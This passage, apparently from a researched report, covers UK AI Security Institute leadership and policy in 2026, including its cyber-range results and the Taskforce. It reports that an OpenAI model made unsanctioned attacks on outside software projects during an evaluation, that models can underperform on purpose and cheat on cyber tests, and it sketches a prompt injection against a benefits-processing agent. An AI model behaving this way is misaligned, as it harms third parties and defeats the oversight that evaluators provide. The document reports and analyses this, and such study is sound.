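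The institute accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. These were decisions about how to run technical work, the area Leung led, but the published account does not identify who made them.

The institute then tightened its controls on internet access, began introducing live monitoring, and planned an outside review by METR. It also created a new test based on the failure, and reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of unsanctioned attack on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

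### Where things stood in December 2026

The institute published its most striking result two months after Leung left. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), released on 1 December, is about a much tougher range than The Last Ones. The range has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in.

Staff spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

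The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research section. They received that goal and no further help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median costs:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

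This does not prove that AI can break into any company. The developer's safeguards were off. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and one important Windows defence was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the task easier than intended.

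Even so, the results strongly suggest that models have improved since April, when Mythos Preview solved a weakly defended network, with a route left open for it, in 3 out of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, two models were reliably finding their own way through a hardened network. The comparison also shows how quickly the institute's tests go out of date.

### What limits the programme

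Most of the known weaknesses in the tests make models look less capable than they are. Limited computing power, a poor scaffold or too few attempts can hide an ability. A model might also do badly on purpose. The Trends Report found that models could do this when told to, and that testers could not always detect it, though the institute had not caught one doing it unprompted. At least one weakness, cheating, can make models look more capable than they are. In July 2026 the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

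Companies also generally give outside evaluators limited time, access and technical information before a release. Longer tasks make the time limit harder to meet, since one typical run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took nearly two days. The developer may also still be changing the model during testing. The two versions of Mythos Preview got quite different results, so even a careful test of the first would have been misleading about the second.

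The institute also has no say over releases, so companies don't have to act on a bad result. They do seem to act on some findings. The safeguards that took seven hours to defeat came after several developers, working with the institute, had added new layers of protection. But the institute did not penalise the developers that had done less.

The institute's access to new models depends on the US government as well as the companies. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the White House reversed its position after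 Narayan lobbied it. On 12 October he confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### Who took over as CTO

The AI Security Institute does not appear to have named a new CTO. Its website listed nobody with that title among its leaders on 22 November 2026, and its published updates up to late October do not announce an appointment.

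The list does name two research directors. Summerfield has been at the institute since Leung's early days there, and Pawan Mudigonda came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve. They may have divided Leung's work as Chief Technology Officer, or de Zoete may have taken on part of it as director. The institute has not said whether it is looking for a successor or has dropped the post.

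## The post of Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, before and after her

For about her last year as CTO, Leung was also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, a job in Downing Street. The adviser tells the Prime Minister what the technology can do and what the government should do about it. The closest thing to a published job description is a few lines from August 2025, in which the UK government said that Leung would help "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI". The government did not define "transformative AI", but people in the field mostly use it for systems that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The government also tied the job to economic growth, a central aim of Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister.

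Leung reported directly to Starmer and to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. Burnham closed the technology secretary's department in July 2026. When Leung's departure was announced that September, the Cabinet Office did not say who had replaced the technology secretary in her reporting line.

### What the adviser can and cannot do

An adviser cannot make decisions for the government, so Leung's influence in the post depended on how much the Prime Minister listened to her. A minister such as Narayan can make decisions in the government's name and has to defend them in Parliament. A civil service director runs part of a department, with staff and a budget, as de Zoete now does at the institute. Leung led a large team as CTO, but the government announced no staff, budget or powers for her as adviser.

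The post of Prime Minister's Adviser on AI is easy to confuse with that of a special adviser, a political appointee who helps a minister in ways that ordinary civil servants are not allowed to. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, special advisers can add party political material to speeches, brief the party and give journalists the party's view. In Downing Street they often include the chief of staff and the head of the Policy Unit, which works on the Prime Minister's own policies.

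Leung was probably not a special adviser. The government did not call her one in either of its notices, and she kept her job at the institute, which is part of the civil service. She also stayed on when Burnham replaced Starmer. A special adviser's appointment ends when the minister who made it leaves office, although Burnham could have reappointed her.

### De Zoete, Clifford and Leung

| | Henry de Zoete | Matt Clifford | Jade Leung |
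|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer | Starmer, then Andy Burnham |
| Left the post | July 2024 | June or July 2025 | End of September 2026 |
| Best-known work | Bletchley summit, founding of the institute | AI Opportunities Action Plan | The institute's testing programme |
| Other public role at the time | Cabinet Office board member | Chair of ARIA, a research funding agency | CTO of the institute |

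Before taking the post, de Zoete was a special adviser at the Department for Education, then founded a technology start-up and sold it to a listed company. *Henry de Zoete*, the Oxford Martin School's profile of him as one of its fellows, credits him with leading Britain's approach to AI under Sunak, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute. He was also one of the country's lead negotiators for the next summit, in Seoul. He left in July 2024, the month Sunak lost the general election.

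Starmer wanted a different kind of work from his adviser. Clifford's main work for him was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to raise growth and make public services more productive. When Starmer launched it in January 2025, he talked about AI that finds blood clots, helps teachers plan lessons and spots potholes (Starmer, 2025, *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*).

Greenberg reported in *PM Appoints New AI Advisor* that Clifford left after six months for personal reasons. The exact date is unclear, as Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) gives June and Markson gives the end of July. Starmer had a replacement by the middle of August.

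In a letter published by UK Parliament, an MP writing for a Commons committee was "concerned" that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role after his time as adviser. Anyone who has held that post knows a lot about how the government thinks about AI, and companies would pay for that knowledge. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended waiting periods for regulators who move to the companies they oversee, and the same argument applies to a Prime Minister's adviser.

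Leung took over as the government was starting to carry out Clifford's plan, so she inherited a growth programme, although her background was in the dangers of AI. All three advisers had another public role, but only hers involved running a large technical operation.

### The case for and against holding both posts

The government did not explain why it let Leung keep both jobs. The best argument for doing so is that the person who led the tests could tell the Prime Minister directly what the results meant.

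The institute's results are easy to get wrong. In December 2025, for example, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The institute's figure was for the odds, so the probability of success rose by a smaller factor. A Prime Minister who hears "five times more likely" overestimates the danger, and an adviser who knows the study can correct the mistake immediately.

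Somebody also has to turn the findings into policy. When the institute released that research, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented it as evidence for decision makers and said it was not meant to recommend policy. Leung could supply the evidence as CTO and recommend policy as adviser. Many governments lack people who can do this and rely on the companies instead, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

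Holding two jobs left Leung less time for each. She split her week between two buildings in a year when the institute was publishing more, testing much more capable models and finding that its tests went out of date within months. Her advisory work covered public services, national security and economic growth, which is a lot for a half-time role. It would be unfair to blame her divided time for the July 2026 incident, because the institute did not say who made the decisions behind it. But a CTO with one job would have had more time for questions such as whether to monitor the tests live.

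The two roles also created a possible conflict of interest. If the institute found a serious fault in a model made by a company that ministers hoped would build data centres in Britain, the head of testing should want it reported in full, but an adviser with a growth brief might have reasons to want it handled quietly.

There is no public evidence that the institute treated the industry more softly. In its December 2025 report, it found holes in every system's safeguards. It also found that models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Leung told reporters that AI development was still "very, very fast", though she also called the improvement in safeguards "a really positive story". The institute keeps some of its results private, so outsiders cannot rule out softer treatment in those results.

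Divided time therefore looks like the more serious objection. A related problem became clear only when she left for personal reasons, which emptied two senior posts at once.

### The Ukraine agreement and the AI Growth Zones

Narayan credited Leung with both the Ukraine deal and the Growth Zones in a farewell tribute. The Cabinet Office described her work more cautiously in the same notice, saying she had "helped shape" the government's approach to advanced AI and supported work in several areas, without mentioning either achievement.

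The Ukraine agreement is the harder of the two to assess. The only evidence the government offered when Leung left was Narayan's tribute, in which he gave no date, terms or results for the agreement and did not explain what she did to secure it. She may well have led the negotiations, since a Prime Minister's adviser can speak to a foreign government with some authority.

The plan for data-centre Growth Zones predates Leung's time as adviser. LabourList's *AI* (2025) listed "several AI growth zones" among Starmer's plans that January, seven months before she took the post. The government had already picked Culham in Oxfordshire for the first one, and it added sites in north-east England and Wales that autumn.

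Leung therefore did not come up with the zones as adviser, but she could have helped to choose the later sites or get them started. Ministers made the announcements. In November 2025, for example, Narayan (2025), in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, wrote to a House of Lords committee about the government's latest steps to drive growth and investment through AI. An adviser's part in such work is rarely made public, so it is hard to confirm or rule out.

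After a zone is named, a data centre there still needs a developer, a grid connection and usually years of construction, so the zones' results by late 2026 were mostly planned investment. Narayan praised Leung for establishing the zones, which is easier than getting data centres built.

### The search for a successor

By October 2026, Burnham was looking for a new AI adviser, as well as advisers on growth and the cost of living. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) cites a Guardian report that he wanted to fill several gaps left in the Downing Street Policy Unit by Starmer's departure.

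The new AI adviser would prepare for the effects of AI on jobs, particularly the junior jobs in professional services that many graduates rely on to start their careers. They would also advise Burnham on frontier AI and the use of AI in public services. This is probably the post that the Cabinet Office had promised to fill "in due course", although the Guardian, as summarised by EconoTimes, linked the vacancy to Starmer's exit rather than to Leung's.

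The emphasis on jobs is new. Leung's published remit mentioned growth and the "impacts" of AI, but not employment. Two of Labour's biggest union backers, Unite and Unison, had been pressing the issue since the Action Plan came out. Economists were also unsure what to expect. In January 2025, LabourList reported, Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, said that AI could eliminate eight million jobs and add nothing to GDP, or eliminate none and add up to £306 billion a year. An adviser could be useful just by working out which outcome was becoming more likely.

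EconoTimes did not mention any plan for the new adviser to also work at the institute. If the job is full-time in the Policy Unit, it removes the conflict of interest in Leung's arrangement, but also the direct link to the testers.

The government does not appear to have announced an appointment by early December. That week Andrew McDonald of Politico called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander", as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He was at least partly joking, but he probably would not have made the joke if Burnham had just hired an expert.

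### The letter of 29 November 2026

A Prime Minister can still get advice on AI without an AI adviser. The best-documented example came two months after Leung left the post, on Sunday 29 November, when de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter as the institute's directors. Leung was Vice-Chair by then. Their names on the letter show who took responsibility for it, but not who else contributed.

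Its main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable system, which then develops the next. If this process worked without people, changes that used to take years might take much less time. The institute thought that the use of AI in research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia.

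De Zoete and Burnikell drew on the institute's three years of research and on data from companies and independent researchers. Two sets of figures stand out in the summary:

- At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision. In February it had been less than 1%.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

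Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing new models. The OpenAI figure also measures how much work the agents do, not how much of it is useful, and a researcher might throw most of it away.

The more persuasive part of the letter does not depend on full automation. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Any mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This could happen while humans are still nominally in charge and, judging by the figures above, it may happen soon.

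The letter also raised the problem of secrecy. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn about AI capabilities long after they start to matter. This is a particular problem for the institute, because testing a model shortly before its public release does little to reduce the risks from its use inside the company.

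De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that progress could be slowed by a shortage of computing power or training data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their statistics came from developers' internal estimates. But they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

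### How Burnham used it

The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair Parliament's specialist committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he read them several passages, including the conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon.

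Burnham read out the directors' caveat that they "remain highly uncertain", but his own language was stronger. In the official release from 10 Downing Street, he said without any such caveat that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The institute had told him that AI could advance beyond human control, but in the headlines this possibility sounded more like a forecast.

Besides the letter, Burnham drew on conversations with the institute and with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom he had spoken to on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. A cyber-attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline. Burnham told the MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The journalist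 Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

The same article cited the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. Leung was his adviser then and for about ten weeks afterwards. Having an expert adviser evidently does not guarantee that a prime minister will make AI a top priority, although she may have helped prepare for what he did later.

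The post may still be necessary, even though the warning reached Burnham without an adviser. De Zoete had done the adviser's job under Sunak, so he knew how to write for a Prime Minister. Burnham also had an AI minister in his Cabinet, an appointment he admitted he "had to be persuaded" to make, and a Taskforce chair, Lord Vallance, who reports to him directly according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. A warning this serious, in the week of a major cyber-attack, was also likely to get through. The vacancy probably matters more for routine decisions, because nobody writes the Prime Minister a four-page letter about those.

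### What followed

Besides setting up the AI Cabinet Committee, Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November, based on four principles:

1. People can control AI and step in when it goes wrong.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
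3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He admitted that the world could not wait until the summit. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The directors had already planned to release draft standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Burnham's other measures, such as a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, were mainly a response to the attack.

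The main weakness of the drafts the directors planned is that they are voluntary. Each developer decides how much danger is acceptable in its own products, and outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its own limits. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business in the country (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). A month earlier, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, had described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder, and writing standards it cannot enforce will not make its position easier.

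Burnham also needs the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. On the day of the committee hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. He had spoken to Burnham two days before, but there is no evidence that the call influenced the decision.

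## The AI Taskforce and the role of its Security Advisor

Leung's other new government post is with the AI Taskforce, which was two months old when the government announced her appointment. Burnham set it up mainly to spread the use of AI and help the economy grow, and its published aims include little about security.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 after Starmer resigned. He removed Liz Kendall as technology secretary and broke up her department, DSIT, which Sunak had created three years earlier. Narayan, until then one of her junior ministers, became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). Ministers who "attend" Cabinet join its meetings but are not full members. Burnham told MPs in September that giving Narayan the seat had "lifted the level of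 the conversation" about AI in government (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

The government divided DSIT's work among three departments, and gave the details in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*:

- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took science, research and support for technology companies.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.
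- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the institute.

The new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) combines 10 Downing Street, a second headquarters in Manchester called No.10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, runs it, and Louise Haigh leads it politically as First Secretary of State (Markson, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, 2026).

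Two days after the fact sheet, the government said that responsibility for the institute would move to the OPMC rather than the Cabinet Office. These are probably two names for the same arrangement, because the two bodies overlap so much.

Experts disagreed about the changes. The Institute for Government had recommended an office like the OPMC in 2024, and its chief executive called the decision "long overdue". But it thought DSIT had been a sensible department that brought related work together. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the journalist James Ball (2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered.

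Two people who knew the government's AI work well were more critical. Hogarth, the institute's Chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Clifford called the closure of DSIT "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute for Government puts the upfront cost of a new department at £15 million or more, with lost productivity costing far more. Downing Street replied that technology would do more for growth inside the departments responsible for the economy.

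The institute fared better than much of DSIT, since it moved as a whole and ended up closer to the Prime Minister. Other parts of AI policy were split up. Two departments now share control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, and Narayan has a joint post in both.

### Who leads the Taskforce, and what it is for

The government launched the Taskforce on 24 July and placed it in the OPMC. Lord Vallance is its Chair. Narayan "will lead the Taskforce", according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott would also lead it.

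These accounts are compatible. A director general is a senior civil servant, so Ilott presumably manages staff and daily work, while Narayan decides what the government wants from them. The Taskforce reports to both Narayan and Romeo. Vallance has direct access to Burnham. That could help when a department refuses to cooperate, but it could also leave staff with conflicting instructions if he and Narayan disagree.

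Ilott, who runs the Taskforce, wrote the institute's first annual review with Leung. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, describes him as "a founding Director" of the institute. He had earlier run the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office and led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid Taskforce. From August 2025 he was DSIT's interim director general for AI, responsible for both AI opportunities and the institute, so he has already dealt with growth and security in the same job.

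Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then science minister under Starmer. He also chairs the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a plan to develop the area between the two cities, so he does not work on the Taskforce full-time.

The Taskforce's job is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. Its stated aims are growth, prosperity and better public services, and it also leads public sector adoption of AI. The launch announcement mentioned security in only two places. Narayan included "secure our country" in a list of what AI was for, and the government mentioned that the institute was moving. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that officials provided little further detail.

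### What a Security Advisor could add

The Cabinet Office's only description of Leung's work, a line about "strategic advice", covered both of her new government roles, so nothing published describes her work for the Taskforce specifically. Nobody has said whom she reports to or whether anyone has to consult her.

The government has given more detail about similar jobs. When Starmer appointed Clifford in January 2025, *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) listed four areas of work, named the people he would report to and stated that he would be unpaid. The government also said whom Leung would report to when she succeeded him. The lack of detail this time may mean that her new job has a light workload, which would fit with her stepping back for personal reasons, but that is a guess.

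According to the July fact sheet, "a Prime Ministerial adviser on AI" would support the Taskforce. Leung held that post at the time, so she was attached to the Taskforce from the start. Her new title suggests that she will keep the security part of that work and leave the rest to her successor as adviser. This is an inference from the titles and dates, and the government has not described the change this way. If it is right, the Taskforce has been short of general advice since the end of September, because Burnham does not seem to have filled the adviser's post.

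The best argument for having a Security Advisor is that using AI more widely creates security problems, and a unit that wants departments to adopt AI quickly has less reason to look for them. If a department used an AI agent to process benefit claims, for example, the agent would need access to personal records and perhaps the power to approve payments. Someone could hide instructions in a claim form to trick the agent into approving a false claim or revealing another person's details. While Leung was CTO, the institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, so she would probably start by asking how much damage the agent could do once its safeguards had failed.

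But the Taskforce can get the same advice elsewhere. The institute is now in the same part of government, Ilott helped to found it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises departments on protecting their systems. Leung may find it easier than an official to object to a popular project, because she is not responsible for delivering it. Nobody seems to doubt her expertise, but her usefulness will probably depend more on how early people consult her, because an adviser who sees a plan only after ministers have announced it can't change much.

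### How it compares with the Vaccine Taskforce

Ministers say they are learning from the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. Vallance helped set it up, and the venture capitalist Kate Bingham chaired it. It ordered several Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Narayan promised to bring its "urgency and importance" to AI, as Markson reported in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026).

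The comparison is easier to make with a list of what made the original successful. Callum Coleman, who works in public affairs at Oxford, and Ed Lawrence, a former Treasury special adviser, provide one in an article for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. According to Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, it had measurable aims, a protected budget, quick decisions from ministers, and permission to take risks. The AI Taskforce has so far matched few of these features in public:

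| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | AI Taskforce, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Number of vaccines bought, and doses delivered by a set time | Broad aims, with no numbers announced |
| Budget | Its own, protected from other uses | None announced |
| Approval | Fast-tracked by ministers, with powers across several departments | The Chair reports to the Prime Minister, but no special process announced |
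| Failed bets | Accepted as a cost of moving fast | No policy announced |

The Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 followed the same model but had a stronger start, because the UK government gave it money and delegated authority from the beginning. The AI Taskforce may have money and powers that the government hasn't published. The October Budget doesn't show whether it does, since the Budget's AI security money went mostly to the institute and other named projects.

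Governments have also begun to use the label "taskforce" more often. In January 2026 one of Starmer's ministers talked about creating new taskforces modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, and three weeks later the government still could not tell Parliament how many there would be, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vaccine Taskforce* (2026). In September Burnham added three more taskforces to the OPMC, for the cost of living, public control of essential services, and community renewal. Their job is to "coordinate departments and ministers", according to the Cabinet Office's *Prime Minister puts public control, community regeneration and cost-of-living at the heart* (2026). If the AI Taskforce works the same way, it is considerably weaker than the Vaccine Taskforce, which could buy vaccines.

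Some of the difference comes from the task. The government could count doses, and people broadly agreed on what success would look like. The goal to "transform public services" has no obvious end point. The Taskforce could still make itself easier to judge by setting narrower targets, such as cutting the waiting time for a particular service by a certain date.

Tolerance of failure is harder to copy safely. When the Vaccine Taskforce backed a vaccine that did not work, the government lost money, but patients were protected because the medicines regulator had to approve every vaccine before use. AI systems have no general equivalent of this approval. The institute does not certify them, and a department can use a faulty one on real cases. It makes sense for the Taskforce to accept failure when it funds a start-up or tests a tool on old data, but much less sense when a system decides who gets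 benefits. A Security Advisor could usefully help the Taskforce tell these situations apart, though there is no evidence yet that this is part of Leung's job.

### The argument for leverage

Coleman and Lawrence want the Taskforce's main mission to be securing guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament. They worry that it will instead focus on getting civil servants to use chatbots a little more.

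Their argument starts with the export controls that President Trump placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, which interrupted British access for three weeks. Britain increasingly relies on such models for cyber-defence and public services, but the most capable ones come from a few foreign companies, and Washington can cut off access at short notice. Building everything at home is unrealistic, so Britain needs leverage, meaning something that the American government and AI companies would not want to lose.

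Coleman and Lawrence think Britain's main source of leverage is its expertise in AI safety, particularly the institute. They suggest using this expertise to develop verification technology, which would let the United States and China each check that the other was keeping to an agreement to slow AI development. They also propose "compute for access" deals, in which Britain would offer American companies good terms for data centres in return for guaranteed use of their models. As a fallback, Britain would keep enough computing power under its own control to run critical services on openly available models.

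A similar argument came from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, called the institute the anchor of Britain's influence over how the world governs AI. They also credited it with helping to create an AI assurance industry, which checks that AI systems work as they should and employs more than 12,500 people in Britain. They did not want leverage to be the Taskforce's single mission, though, and argued that it and growth at home would reinforce each other. (Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI, which Leung helped to found.)

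The June controls cut off the institute as well. Coleman and Lawrence admit this, but it is a serious problem for their case, because the institute is Britain's best asset and did not protect even its own access. The White House relented in September after Narayan lobbied it over a second interruption, so the institute may have some influence in Washington. But one reversal is weak evidence of that, and far from a guarantee.

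The data centre deals would give AI companies a reason to lobby for Britain, but the American government would still make the decision. Britain is also a poor place to build data centres. Cavanaugh and Singer report that industrial electricity costs about three times as much as in America and that some projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection. Coleman and Lawrence want the Taskforce to have powers over the energy and housing ministries to speed things up, which would be a large change from its present role. Verification is more promising because other countries might need it and few can provide it, but its value depends on the United States and China wanting an agreement.

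The government shares the worry but has not adopted the mission. In October Narayan called dependence on foreign technology "a question of democratic power". He told HM Treasury's audience for the Budget package, which included money for chip design in Edinburgh, that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". He has also suggested that Britain could use its experience in chip design to develop AI verification. Ministers have taken up parts of the proposal, but the Taskforce's published aims are still growth, public services and adoption.

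Leung's post would matter more if Britain bargained with the expertise she helped to build, because few people would know better how much an American company would value it.

### The security pledges of October 2026

At Imperial College London on 12 October, less than two weeks after Leung left her full-time jobs, Narayan announced measures against AI threats. Two trials had already helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and he wanted to extend this work. A central monitoring service had also cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

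Narayan divided the new work among several people and organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported:

- He, the security minister Dan Jarvis and the cyber minister at DCMS would lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems.
- Jarvis would lead a cross-government programme against cyber-attacks.
- DCMS, the NCSC and the institute would work out how to contain AI agents that get out of control.
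- The government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

The Taskforce is missing from this list, although Narayan leads it. This suggests its role in security is small, or at least that ministers do not think of it first when they assign security work. It also suggests an adviser could usefully look for gaps, which somebody needs to do now that responsibility is spread across so many places.

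Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, thought the pledges contained few firm commitments. She told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that ministers would "consider" some protections and "explore" others but had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even incident reporting might apply only to the victims, such as a water company whose systems an AI agent had attacked, and not to the agent's developer.

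Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but should not rely on law alone. He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. MPs had already asked him for a more definite position. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, wrote to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

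By the end of November, 10 Downing Street had provided some of the detail. It promised to pass the Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, bring data centres under the rules, and increase fines for organisations that cut corners. It also set a date for the National Cyber Action Plan. For government services, ministers promised only to review whether the new rules should apply. These commitments partly address Polo's complaint about timing. Her more important point still stands, because the new duties fall on the organisations that AI might harm, and none requires a developer to make a model safer or let the institute test it.

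### The AI Cabinet Committee

Cabinet committees are small groups of ministers who can make decisions for the whole government. The AI committee that Burnham announced on 30 November has the job of "unlocking" the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, so its stated purpose includes safety, which the Taskforce's never quite did.

The announcement did not name the committee's other members or mention the Taskforce. Officials in the Taskforce will probably prepare proposals, ministers on the committee will decide on them, and the Taskforce will then make sure that departments follow through. Committees and their supporting officials usually work this way, but the government has not confirmed this arrangement.

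If so, the committee could fix one of the Taskforce's main weaknesses. A coordinating unit can ask the energy department to connect a data centre sooner, or the health department to delay an unsafe AI tool, but either department can argue or stall. Departments would find it much harder to ignore a decision by a committee chaired by the Prime Minister. The committee would give the Taskforce some of the authority Coleman and Lawrence wanted, without new legal powers.

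The committee could also push the Taskforce aside. Burnham called for it after the institute warned him directly, and he may keep going to the institute for advice on the most serious risks. The Taskforce would then be left with its original aims, growth and public services. In that case Leung would probably have more influence on safety as the institute's Vice-Chair than as the Taskforce's Security Advisor.

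## Who runs the institute, and what a Vice-Chair can do

Henry de Zoete, the institute's Director, makes most of its decisions, so Leung's influence as Vice-Chair depends largely on whether he listens to her. The government published a job description for the Director when it advertised that post in June 2026, but it has not published one for the Chair or Vice-Chair.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the Director leads on policy, national security and operations. The job includes advising ministers, deciding what Britain wants from international work on AI safety, dealing with AI developers and managing an organisation of about 200 people. The advertised salary started at £100,000, so a new Director could earn less than some of the institute's researchers.

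These were the main posts in late November 2026:

| Post | Holder | What the holder decides |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Henry de Zoete | Policy, national security work, operations and international strategy |
| Chief Strategy Officer | Nate Burnikell | Presumably strategy, but no published list of duties |
| Research Directors | Chris Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda | Presumably the research in their own areas |
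| Chair | Ian Hogarth | No published powers |
| Vice-Chair | Jade Leung | No published powers |
| Chief Research Officer | Nobody listed | Scientific direction, according to the June advert |
| Chief Scientist | Nobody listed | The last holder advised on both research and policy |

The advert's job description does not mention a Chair. It says the Director and a Chief Research Officer would lead the AI Security Institute as equals, but the institute's list of leaders in November did not include a Chief Research Officer.

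Burnikell may be doing part of that job. He is a career civil servant who was head of safety at the 2023 taskforce. Before his promotion in August, he set the institute's research strategy and led its testing teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The institute also called de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors" when it published their letter to Burnham.

The institute still looks short of senior scientists. Leung stepped down as CTO in September, and Geoffrey Irving, the Chief Scientist, also left in 2026. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he had come to spend about 80% of his technical advising time across most of the institute's research teams. In October the institute was inviting people to express interest in becoming a Research Director.

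### Three directors in under three years

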